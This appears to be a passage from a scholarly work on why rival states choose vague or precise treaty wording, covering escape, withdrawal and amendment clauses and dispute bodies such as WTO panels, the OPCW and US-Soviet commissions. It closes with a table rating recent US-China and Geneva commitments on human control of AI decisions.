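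The wording also affected how hard it was for a government to get what it wanted. The Reagan administration could have withdrawn from the ABM Treaty with six months' notice and then tested in space, but it would have had to take responsibility for ending the agreement. The phrase "other physical principles" let it claim the same freedom while remaining a party. The Soviet military had no comparable reading of Article VI(b) and had to rely on a claim about space tracking that its own government did not believe.

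## Why states choose loose wording, and the formal clauses that can replace it

The negotiators of 1972 foresaw new kinds of missile defense and still settled for a loose phrase, so the dispute over lasers in orbit did not come from careless drafting. Governments still choose loose wording, even with rivals, although they can foresee the disputes. They could get part of what they want from a vague term by using a clause on expiry, amendment, withdrawal or escape. Which clause would suit them depends on why they wanted the vagueness.

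### Four reasons for vagueness

Nobody can foresee everything a treaty will need to cover. A limit on "threatening aircraft" could cover armed drones and whatever comes after them, which a limit of 100 bombers would not. Governments are also unsure about their own future needs. An air force that may want 90 bombers in ten years, or 120, has reason to prefer "a small number" to either figure, because the vague wording postpones the decision.

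Vague wording can also make possible an agreement that a disagreement would otherwise block. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) gives an example from women's rights. One state bans discrimination at work and has an agency to enforce the ban. Another has the ban but no agency. Each would rather have no treaty than change its own law to match the other's, but each can accept the other keeping its law, and both want to raise standards in countries with weaker protections. If the treaty requires enforcement agencies only "when possible", both can sign without changing their laws, and countries without a ban still have to adopt one.

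The drafters of the American Convention on Human Rights also chose loose wording. Twelve of the 23 members of the Organization of American States allowed abortion in some cases, so the convention protects the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". The words "in general" let every government defend the article to its own public.

This solution works much less well for limits on weapons. In the women's rights example, each state gains from the treaty even if the other reads it more loosely. Koremenos and Hong contrast this with a superpower treaty that said only "reduce ballistic weapons". Any reduction would comply, and a state that cut deeply while its rival cut very little would be worse off than with no treaty. They call this a coordination problem, meaning that the parties lose badly if they miss one particular outcome. The two countries that disagreed about "a small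 number of bombers" had this problem.

Diplomats have many ways of writing around a disagreement. *Climate Change Agreements* (Bellinger 2016) describes a paper by Sue Biniaz, the State Department's top environmental lawyer for more than 25 years, on punctuation and 30 other devices that climate negotiators have used. Sometimes, however, the parties disagree about whether to have an agreement at all. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional weapons, argues that when such a disagreement persists under international pressure to act, states create weak, face-saving institutions. In these cases, the governments may never have expected the text to restrain anyone.

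Leaders also need approval at home. If Goldstein and Martin are right that exact terms mobilize opponents, vague terms should generally be easier to ratify, but they may be harder to ratify in agreements between rivals. Koremenos and Hong note that many American senators have argued that unequal cuts in nuclear weapons would badly hurt the side that cut more, and a vague treaty does not assure these senators that the cuts will be equal.

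Evidence from environmental treaties also points the other way. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, scored five agreements on the ozone layer and the climate for precision and compared countries' decisions to ratify them between 1980 and 2018. Countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer agreements, and ratifying a vague one was associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. But five agreements are a very small sample, and they differ in much more than wording. The precision score is also higher for agreements that offer incentives to developing countries, and some governments may have ratified for those incentives.

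A powerful state may want loose wording because it leaves room for discretion. If the other states need its participation, it can hold out for terms it can later interpret in its own favor without openly breaking them. Weaker states get the same wording but cannot as easily get their interpretation accepted. Most of this advantage disappears between equally powerful states.

### Counting vague words

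Gastinger and Schmidtke (2023) looked for some of these motives in the founding treaties of 76 international organizations. They collected words that scholars had treated as signs of vagueness, such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "necessary", and added synonyms from a thesaurus to make a list of 54. In the average treaty, 9.3 percent of sentences contained at least one of these words. The founding declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no such sentences. The highest share, 23.4 percent, was in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, from which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) developed.

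The share was about 15 percentage points higher when exactly one major power was among the founders, which fits the argument about discretion. It was about 20 points higher for organizations whose founders gave permanent staff the most authority than for those whose founders gave them the least. Founders who trust a secretariat to work out the details have less need to settle them in the treaty, so vague wording does not necessarily mean that they failed to agree. The number of founding states had no clear effect, although one might expect a larger group to have more disagreements to cover with vague wording.

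The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because the two effects add up to 35 points, more than the whole range of scores in the sample. The finding about power also disappeared when the researchers used a finer measure, based on how unequally military and economic resources were divided among the founders. Gastinger and Schmidtke claim only to have found correlations.

The results also depend on the list of words. It leaves out "good faith", the phrase that makes Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty so hard to apply, because the researchers wanted only words that drafters choose to leave more room for interpretation. A word count also misses what an agreement omits. ASEAN's declaration is very short, sets up no powerful secretariat or structured way of making decisions, and requires so little that it has few provisions that could be vague.

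The study is at best indirect evidence about agreements between rivals. It covers only organizations with at least 50 permanent staff, so a treaty like New START would not qualify. It also excludes annexes and protocols, where arms control negotiators put many of their most exact rules. Its measure of power identifies organizations that one major power could dominate. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all signed the Helsinki Final Act, so by this measure no state dominated it, and one would expect a more exact text based on the study's results.

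### Why the Helsinki Final Act was vague

The Helsinki Final Act fits poorly with the claim that rivals favor precision. Negotiators from both Cold War alliances and from neutral countries argued over every word for more than two years, in thousands of official sessions, and produced the vaguest of the 76 texts.

The Final Act was vague partly because it was not legally binding. Koremenos (2011) cites the legal scholar Oscar Schachter, who observed that lawyers often take very general wording as a sign that states did not intend to bind themselves. The vagueness and the lack of legal force may therefore have been parts of the same decision. But a non-binding text can still contain exact terms, as parts of the Final Act did. The participants promised to announce military maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops, normally at least 21 days in advance, but they promised only to treat applications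 from divided families "in a positive and humanitarian spirit".

The difference between these two promises fits Koremenos and Hong's argument. An army can use an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, so a state that announced its own maneuvers while its rival kept quiet could be in more danger than before. Each state therefore needed to know exactly what each side would announce. On emigration, Western governments wanted Moscow to let more people leave, but their own countries were no less safe if it let out fewer than they had hoped. They could reasonably consider a loose promise better than none, especially as Moscow badly wanted the conference to endorse Europe's postwar borders.

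People could still quote loosely worded promises. In 1976 Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record violations of the Final Act. They could use the text to argue their case, but they could not make the Soviet government accept their reading of it, and the authorities imprisoned several of the group's members.

Helsinki therefore suggests only that rivals want exact terms for conduct where one side's falling short would leave the other worse off than having no agreement. The Final Act may also be less loosely worded than the word count implies. Abbott and colleagues called it "moderately precise", and counting all sentences equally gives its few exact lines on maneuvers very little weight beside many pages on trade, culture and travel.

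### Precision in a random sample

Koremenos and Hong used a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Two trained coders read each agreement and judged how easily someone could tell whether a party was complying. A third coder reviewed all the precision ratings and changed 15 percent of them, all but one by a single step.

| Subject | Agreements | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
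|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 0% | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Environment | 43 | 2% | 28% | 49% | 21% |
| Human rights | 41 | 7% | 32% | 46% | 15% |
| Security | 47 | 2% | 17% | 45% | 36% |

Nineteen percent of security agreements were vague to some degree, compared with 2 percent of economic agreements, though the share of very precise agreements was the same in both areas. Human rights agreements were the vaguest. Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, argues that this vagueness does not show bad faith and that states that intend to cooperate can rationally choose imprecise terms.

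The statistical results support her. Once Koremenos and Hong accounted for the number of parties and the kind of problem they faced, the gap in precision between human rights and security agreements shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Some agreements had to achieve one particular outcome, as in the example of unequal missile cuts. For these, the odds of a more precise rating were about six times as high as for agreements where the parties merely preferred different outcomes.

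The coders had to infer what problem the states faced from the agreement's goals and historical background, which leaves room for error, although different people rated the wording. Few of the security agreements were between rivals. The coders recorded serious uncertainty about what the other side wanted in only seven security agreements (15 percent). Koremenos and Hong give the Cold War superpowers as an example of such uncertainty.

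### Whether states carry out loosely worded promises

Negotiators who accept a vague provision usually hope that it will do some good. Whether it does is difficult to test, because states tend to reserve firm wording for promises they expect to keep easily. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) studied the Paris Principles of 1991, whose drafters had little chance to choose their wording this way. The Principles call on every country to set up an independent human rights agency and describe how to design it.

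Fifty people from 35 countries attended the three-day meeting in Paris, and few of them represented governments. A working group of four wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the others adopted it on the last day without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged and without a vote. Some choices of wording were close to accidental. For example, the drafters neglected features of Latin American ombudsmen largely because hardly anyone present knew about them.

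Linos and Pegram recorded whether agencies in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards, such as the power to start their own investigations. The Paris Principles recommend some of these safeguards firmly and others in vague, optional or conditional language, and omit the rest. The three groups had been about equally common before 1991, were about equally controversial at the meeting and received similar ratings from experts.

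Agencies set up after the meeting were much more likely to have the firmly recommended safeguards. They were no more likely to have the weakly recommended safeguards than safeguards the Principles left out. In authoritarian states, the weakly recommended safeguards even seem to have become rarer than before 1991. This finding is more tentative, since the countries that set up agencies before and after the meeting may have differed in other ways.

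Linos and Pegram attribute the pattern to what outsiders can check. A government that wants credit for complying, but finds it burdensome, will concentrate on the firm provisions and put less effort into the others. In a shorter account of their research, they warn that states may meet a climate agreement's firm obligations to cut emissions and neglect its loosely worded ones on adapting to climate change. They also expect states with hostile neighbors to concentrate on the firm provisions of an arms control agreement and perhaps disarm less in other ways. Navies did something similar when they built large cruisers after the Washington treaty had limited their battleships. If this is right, adding a promise of "general restraint" to an exact missile limit may achieve nothing, and negotiators should not give up much to obtain it.

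The evidence comes from a setting without rivalry, since no country is in danger when its neighbor's human rights agency cannot investigate complaints. The study also measured how governments designed the agencies, not what the agencies achieved. Koremenos and Hong point out a less encouraging result for exact wording. In Morrow's study of the laws of war, the clarity of the rules made a difference to reciprocity when at least one of the enemies had not ratified the treaty, but had no discernible effect when both had.

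### Expiry and renegotiation

Formal clauses let states adjust an agreement later while keeping its current requirements clear. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that the typical agreement has a fixed duration and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. More than 80 percent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. States have to write such clauses into their agreements because the Vienna Convention presumes that no party may withdraw from a treaty that does not mention termination or withdrawal.

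Such clauses are a good substitute for vague wording when states are uncertain about the future, but they help less when states disagree about the present. If two governments cannot agree on what counts as a heavy missile, an end date will not settle the question, although it may reduce the harm to the side that loses the argument. A powerful state that wants to judge each case for itself may not accept any of these clauses in place of vague wording.

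An end date can make the first agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that states that care a great deal about the future have more to lose by cheating, but also bargain longer and harder because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, describe Koremenos's solution, which is to agree to renegotiate after a fixed term. The parties then have less reason to fight over the first terms, and the prospect of a new agreement still gives them a reason to comply.

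That prospect has to be realistic, and the repeated game can show how realistic. Take the exact terms from the earlier example, with a yearly surplus of 1, a gain from cheating of 2 and δ = 0.9. The treaty now lasts ten years, and if no alarm has ended it by then, the parties renew it on the same terms with probability *r*. In the final year, a state that cheats puts only the renewal at risk, so it will comply if

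δ(β − α)rV₁₀ ≥ g,

where V₁₀ is the value of a new ten-year treaty. If q = δ(1 − α) = 0.882, then

V₁₀ = s(1 − q¹⁰) / ((1 − q)(1 − rq¹⁰)) ≈ 6.06 / (1 − 0.285r).

The condition holds only if *r* is at least about 0.41. If both sides think renewal is less likely than that, each expects the other to cheat in the last year. They then have less reason to comply in the year before, and the same reasoning can spread to earlier years until the treaty fails. Negotiators can reduce this danger by starting renewal talks years before the treaty ends.

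An end date also leaves the parties with no agreement if they do not reach a new one in time, as happened with New START. Rosendorff and Milner think renegotiating a whole agreement takes more effort than using an escape clause and is less likely to succeed.

### Amendment, reservations and withdrawal

When the uncertainty is about technology, states can fix the main commitment and make the technical lists easier to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons in general terms and lists particular chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Members can change the lists without a new round of ratification. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer with a Novichok nerve agent, a type not then on the lists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In 2019 the members, including Britain and Russia, agreed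 to add Novichok agents. The general ban already covered such weapons, but the change made clear what states had to declare.

Rivals will usually allow a quick procedure for changing a treaty only when the changes concern details. The New START parties could change the treaty's protocol through their joint commission as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations, and bringing Russia's underwater drone under the limits would plainly have affected them. Larger groups can let a majority bind every member, whereas any change to a treaty between two rivals needs the consent of both. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries present can tighten the cuts for substances already covered, and the decision binds all parties.

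A state that objects to one article of a treaty can sometimes join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies the article for that state. In the Koremenos and Hong sample, 32 percent of human rights agreements and 13 percent of security agreements had at least one reservation. Fifteen states have reservations to the adoption article in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, including several Islamic states where the law does not recognize adoption in the Western sense. Because these states could make reservations, the article could stay fairly clear for everyone else. In a treaty between only two states, a reservation amounts to a proposal to renegotiate.

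A withdrawal clause lets a state that can no longer accept a treaty leave lawfully instead of cheating or straining the treaty's wording. How safe this is for its rival depends on the notice period. Suppose the rival needs 12 months from the notice to respond, and the departing state could gain a dangerous lead within two months of being free to act. With three months' notice, the departing state could have its lead after five months, leaving the rival exposed for another seven. Ten months' notice would give the rival enough time. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. These periods are reasonable if the departing state would have to build new weapons, but short if it has spare warheads ready to load.

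### Paying to escape

Withdrawal ends all of a state's commitments under a treaty, even if the state has trouble with only one of them and only for a year. An escape clause lets it suspend a commitment temporarily and remain a party. Rosendorff and Milner model such a clause for two governments that have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each year, an unexpected event, such as a surge of imports, may change the political gain, *B*, that a government would get from protecting an industry. The government can comply, pay a penalty *k* and protect the industry for that year, or protect it without paying, in which case the other side never cooperates again.

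Let *K* be the highest penalty that a government would pay to keep the agreement alive. The government then follows a simple strategy:

- if B is less than k, it complies;
- if B is at least k, and k is no more than K, it pays and escapes;
- if B and k are both greater than K, it abandons the agreement.

Suppose that cheating is worth 2 in an ordinary year and 10 in a rare bad year, and that the penalty for escape is 5. The government complies in an ordinary year because the penalty exceeds the gain. In a bad year it accepts the penalty of 5 to gain 10, then complies again the next year. This works only if *K* is at least 5. If the penalty were 1, the government would escape every year, and the agreement would barely restrain it. If the penalty were above *K*, the government would leave the agreement in a bad year if the temptation was also above *K*.

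A government pays the penalty voluntarily because it wants to keep the agreement, and paying shows others that it intends to return to compliance. Rosendorff and Milner therefore give international institutions only the task of checking that the penalty was paid and telling everyone else.

Their evidence from trade is mostly about cost. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters abroad or face retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times in about three decades after 1970. The two procedures deal with different complaints, so cost may not explain the whole difference. But trade officials evidently thought it mattered, because when they set up the World Trade Organization, they barred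 retaliation for the first three years of an escape to make the clause more attractive.

An escape clause can also bring vagueness back into an agreement. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency if it was in "fundamental disequilibrium", but even economists could not agree on how to apply the term. Rosendorff and Milner say that governments often invoked this provision and that the provision limited cooperation.

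### Why escape is riskier in security than in trade

Rosendorff and Milner observe that the ABM and INF treaties and most of the SALT agreements had no escape clause. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms control, partly because the public is less organized and the armed forces often help negotiate the terms. This may be true in most years, but Reagan's decision to pursue missile defenses in 1983 put considerable pressure on the ABM Treaty. The harm that one side's use of an escape clause would do to the other probably better explains why these agreements had none.

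To include that harm in the worked example, suppose a state loses *h* whenever its rival escapes. Each state gets 1 from the agreement in an ordinary year and has a 5 percent chance of a bad year, and the two states' bad years never coincide. With δ = 0.9 and a penalty of 5, an agreement in which both sides use the clause is worth 12.5 − 0.5*h* to each state, and *K* is 0.9 times that.

| Harm from a rival's escape (h) | Value of the agreement | Highest acceptable penalty (K) | What a state does in a bad year |
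|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | Pays 5 and returns |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.75 | Pays 5 and returns |
| 15 | 5 | 4.5 | Leaves |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.25 | Leaves |

When the harm is 5, the clause is clearly useful, because without it the first bad year would end the agreement, which would then be worth only about 6.6. But as the harm grows, each state has less reason to pay the penalty to keep an agreement that exposes it to the other's escapes. Negotiators could lower the penalty, but it must stay above 2, or states would escape in ordinary years too. Once the harm exceeds about 23, no penalty is both low enough for states to pay in bad years and high enough to deter escapes in ordinary ones.

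When a state suspends a trade commitment, the harm is usually moderate and temporary. Foreign exporters lose sales for a while, and the state can compensate them by lowering a different tariff. But a state that suspends a missile limit for a year still has the extra missiles when the year ends, along with what it learned from any banned tests. Its rival cannot be sure that the suspension is temporary. If the rival waits to find out, it may respond too late, and it is hard to think of a payment that would make up for that.

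In security agreements, one state's use of an escape clause is also more likely to prompt its rival to use one. Rosendorff and Milner assume, for simplicity, that political shocks in the two countries are independent, and say that correlated shocks would not change their main result. But in security, one state's escape may be the emergency that leads its rival to escape. Both could then arm within the rules, and neither would want to stop first.

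Governments have nevertheless used escape clauses in arms treaties. Under Article 21 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States or Japan could exceed the treaty's limits if it decided that new warships built by an outside country threatened its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion. These rules made any use of the clause visible and limited the advantage it could bring. But there was no penalty for using it, and each government judged its own security needs. A successor treaty of 1936 had similar provisions. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose its building plans, Britain, the United States and France used those provisions to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, and they never restored the lower limit.

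## Who decides what an agreement means

Under the London Naval Treaty, each government judged for itself whether foreign warships justified building more of its own. In other fields, states and their citizens leave such judgments to an outside body, and vague wording then causes much less trouble. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could cover almost any contract. Companies can plan around it because courts have clarified its meaning case by case for more than a century. The European Economic Community's general ban on distorting competition likewise grew into a rich body of law, as Abbott and colleagues observe.

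### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what the parties must do in some situations. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter (2000), in *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, regard contracts between states as necessarily incomplete, because their subjects are complex and the future is uncertain. The parties can put more effort into negotiating detailed terms in advance, or they can give someone authority to fill the gaps later.

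To close the gaps in the hypothetical bomber treaty, negotiators would have to agree on how to treat armed drones, tankers that could carry bombs and aircraft under repair. They would spend months on some cases that never arise. If they instead limited "threatening aircraft" and appointed three arbitrators, they could sign sooner, and the arbitrators would rule on drones only if one side built them. Exact terms leave an outside body less to decide, so precision may indicate a low level of delegation, as Bradley and Kelley (2008) note in *The Concept of International Delegation*. This fits Gastinger and Schmidtke's finding that organizations with powerful staffs tend to have vaguer founding treaties.

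Rival states are unlikely to make a standard precise through a series of rulings. American courts hear enough accident cases to give "due care" a fairly settled meaning, but two nuclear powers might have only five serious disputes in twenty years. Arbitrators would have few precedents to work from, and any one ruling might affect the balance of forces.

The two governments would also have to find arbitrators whom both trusted. To prove its case, the accuser might have to show them photographs or intercepted messages that reveal how it spies. A state that loses a trade case usually loses some sales, but one that loses a case about missile defenses may have to give up something it thinks it needs to survive. If it would disobey such a ruling, its rival gains little from being able to ask for one.

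Iran and the United States created a tribunal in 1981, after the hostage crisis, to settle financial claims. Each government appointed three of the nine members, and the other three came from third countries. Awards to Americans were paid from an account funded with Iranian assets, so Iran could not refuse to pay. Keohane and colleagues report that two Iranian judges nevertheless assaulted a Swedish colleague in 1984. The two governments could set aside money to cover the awards, but they could not have secured compliance with a ruling about missiles in the same way.

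### Independence, access and embeddedness

Keohane and his co-authors compare dispute bodies on three features. One is independence, which is how free the people deciding a case are from government control. It depends on who appoints them and for how long, how much discretion the law leaves them, and whether they have enough money and staff. The least independent bodies consist of national representatives who bargain with each other, and Keohane and his co-authors put the arrangements under SALT in this group.

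Access is how easily anyone other than a government can bring a case. In the European Community, an importer of French liqueur could get its complaint to the European Court through a German court. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), only governments can sue, although American companies often lobby for a case and help to prepare it.

Embeddedness is how far a ruling takes effect without further action by the government that lost. National courts in the European Community enforce the European Court's rulings against their own governments. A state that ignores a ruling by the International Court of Justice also becomes legally obliged to repair the damage, but usually no domestic court will make it comply.

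The authors expect bodies that score highly on all three features to hear more cases, depart further from what governments want and put more pressure on them to comply. They call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. A high score doesn't give a rival state a reason to favor a body, since each feature removes a point at which that state could have stopped a case.

Three existing arrangements leave governments with different amounts of control:

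| Body | Who may bring a question | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel | Any member government | Independent experts | A binding ruling, unless the loser appeals or every member rejects it |
| Chemical weapons organization | Any member government | Inspectors report the facts, and member governments judge them | Demands to comply, loss of rights or referral to the UN |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaty commissions | Either government | Both governments together | An agreed solution, or none |

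### A trade panel and "essential security interests"

In 2016 Russia required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan to enter Russia from Belarus, and barred some goods from transit without an exemption. Ukraine complained to the WTO that these measures violated the freedom of transit in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Russia invoked GATT Article XXI rather than defend the measures on their merits. The article lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia said that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that a panel could not review the matter.

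The words "which it considers" could apply only to whether an action was necessary, or also to what a state's essential interests are, or also to whether there was an emergency. In its 2019 report, the WTO panel rejected the last and broadest reading. The panelists reasoned that the listed circumstances limit the exception, and that they could not do so if the state invoking it could decide whether they existed. They defined an emergency as armed or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic quarrels alone did not qualify.

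The negotiating record supported this reading. In 1947 the War Department's representative on the American delegation proposed that each member interpret the exception for itself. His colleagues rejected this and, after a vote, left each state to judge only whether its action was necessary. One delegate said it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to include such an easy escape. In 2019 American lawyers claimed much the same freedom that the delegation had rejected.

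The panelists also had to decide what "essential security interests" meant. According to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a 2020 case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, they limited the phrase to a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Within those limits, a state can generally define its own interests, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. Its measures must also plausibly protect those interests. Russia passed this lenient test because the conflict with Ukraine was close to the "hard core" of war, and Russia could then decide for itself what was necessary. Ukraine lost, and neither side appealed.

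The panel split a phrase that seemed to leave the decision to each state into several questions, some of which an outsider could answer. A tribunal could in principle do the same for the "extraordinary events" that let a state withdraw from an arms treaty. But the facts before the panel were unusually easy to establish. Russia's representative described the emergency only as a "hypothetical question", to avoid disclosing information, and the panel confirmed it from UN resolutions and other countries' sanctions. A dispute over a secret missile might have no such public record.

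Other panels applied the exception more strictly in December 2022, finding that no emergency justified American tariffs on steel and aluminum, which Washington had defended on national security grounds. The United States rejected the findings and appealed. The appeal kept the findings from taking effect because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, as the United States has blocked new appointments to it.

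Any losing government can now appeal "into the void", to a WTO Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case. Under the old GATT, the loser could veto a panel's report, which is why Keohane and colleagues rated that system low on embeddedness. The WTO abolished the veto, but the Appellate Body's paralysis has in effect restored it. The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In February 2026 the United States, which was keeping the Appellate Body empty, appealed to it against a ruling on US tax credits in a case that China had brought (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

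On 24 November, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that were not in the agreements, and cites 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not those examples are valid, a government that lets a judge interpret vague terms risks being held to obligations it did not agree to.

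The WTO's director-general calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. Members had brought 55 new cases by October despite the paralysis of the appeals body, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many losing governments choose not to appeal, and in 2020 some members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, set up an interim arrangement for hearing appeals by arbitration, which the United States has not joined. Panels are therefore still useful to governments that want a ruling, but a member outside the arrangement can block a ruling against it if the issue matters enough to it. In such cases, two trading partners are closer than they were before 2019 to being rivals with no judge.

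### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) finds facts and leaves most of the judgment to governments. Its inspectors routinely visit sites that members have declared. If a member suspects another of hiding something elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, and the suspected state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or beyond the convention's scope.

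The host can protect its secrets by covering equipment, removing sensitive papers and negotiating over which rooms the inspectors enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, but the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The inspectors then report what they found, and the council considers whether the state has broken the convention.

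These rules address Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying. Yet no member has requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, or members may have thought a request too risky. A government that names a site may reveal how it learned about it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence even if it moved the weapons in time, and it may request an inspection of the accuser in return. The accuser bears most of these risks, while every member benefits from exposing a violation, so each has some reason to wait for another to act.

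OPCW members have been readier to act after chemical attacks. In 2018 they voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the organization's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021, after investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia rejected the findings, but it had no veto in the OPCW, unlike in the UN Security Council.

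### Commissions without a third party

The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which also dealt with SALT I's interim agreement on missile launchers. American and Soviet delegations met at least twice a year, and either could raise a question about compliance. Neither could outvote the other, and they kept their proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them. The Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START worked in much the same way.

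The earlier commission settled a question about old missile launchers. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union to add launchers on submarines if it dismantled older ones, under procedures the commission worked out in 1974. In early 1976 the Soviet delegation admitted missing the deadline for dismantling several dozen launchers. The two sides agreed that the Soviet Union would finish by 1 June and would not begin sea trials of any more of the new submarines until then, and it kept to both terms. The same commission could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which ended only when Soviet leaders gave way.

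New START's commission dealt with matters such as how many missile tests the two sides would share flight data on, but it did not resolve Russia's complaint about the conversion of American bombers and submarine launchers. In November 2022 Russia called off a session in Cairo shortly before it was due to start, and the commission did not meet again before the treaty expired.

Some American officials thought such commissions were too weak to be useful. In 1985 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complained to Reagan that the Standing Consultative Commission had become a carpet under which Soviet violations were swept. Talks can also give a violator time, as when Soviet builders kept working at Krasnoyarsk while the delegations met. If the talks are secret, allies and legislators may not learn enough to put pressure on the violator.

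The Soviet delegation would probably have found it harder to admit a missed deadline in public, or to a court that could declare a breach, than in confidential talks. A state may also have to reveal technical details to explain a suspicious silo or radar, and it is more likely to share them with a few of its rival's experts than with the whole world. Confidential talks therefore work well for resolving mistakes and misunderstandings, but they can do little about a government that has decided to cheat. The public record makes the commissions look worse than they were, because disputes the delegations settled quietly attracted much less attention than those they could not settle.

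### Whether precision can replace a judge

The repeated game gives a rough estimate of what each kind of body could add. Suppose a commission resolves three-quarters of false alarms, but a state that has cheated also manages to explain away a quarter of the true ones. Suppose also that a trusted tribunal sees the same 80 percent of conduct as the parties, recognizes 90 percent of the breaches it sees, and mistakes lawful conduct for a breach 5 percent of the time. Both sides accept its rulings. The other numbers, including the gain of 2 from cheating, are the same as before.

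| Terms and body | False-alarm rate (α) | Detection rate (β) | Value of the agreement | Expected loss from cheating | Restraint holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, no body | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.64 | No |
| Vague, commission | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 1.6 | No |
| Vague, tribunal | 0.04 | 0.72 | 7.4 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Exact, no body | 0.02 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Exact, commission | 0.005 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 5.1 | Yes |

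In this example, exact terms without a judge do slightly better than vague terms with a good one. If the loser can block the tribunal's rulings, as at the WTO, the parties must again interpret the vague terms themselves, as in the top row. Under vague terms, a commission more than doubles the expected loss from cheating, but the loss is still too small to sustain restraint. Under exact terms, a commission weakens deterrence a little but raises the average time to the first false alarm from 50 periods to 200. Rivals with exact terms can give each other the benefit of the doubt and still deter cheating, so a commission too weak to sustain a vague treaty can make a precise one last longer.

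Precise terms can therefore settle much of what a judge would otherwise decide when the parties can see the relevant facts and need to know only whether they amount to a breach. Precision did not help the parties establish the range of Russia's 9M729 missile, but a judge without access to the missile would have had the same difficulty. The lack of a judge matters more when the drafters left something out. A tribunal applying a limit on "threatening aircraft" could decide that it covered armed drones even if one side objected. If the agreement instead limited bombers and provided only a commission to discuss the limit, the state building the drones would have to agree to count them, and it would probably want something in return.

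## What rival states have agreed about human control of AI decisions

Agreements between rival states can work if their terms are exact, or if both sides accept a judge to interpret looser ones. So far, the commitments between the United States and China on handing decisions to AI systems have had neither exact terms nor a judge that both accept.

The table rates four commitments on the three dimensions of Abbott and colleagues. Three are between the United States and China alone. The fourth comes from a Geneva conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

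| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Third-party delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Low: a political statement that both governments published | Low to moderate: it names one decision but leaves "human control" undefined | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Low: a political announcement | Low: a deadline for the next exchange, but no known definition of an incident | None |
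| Trump–Xi understanding at Shenzhen, November 2026 | Very low: an oral understanding, known mainly from one side | Very low: one official gave three versions | None |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Undecided: governments have not settled what legal force the result will have | Low: a two-year term, but no agreed limits | Very low: governments decide by consensus |

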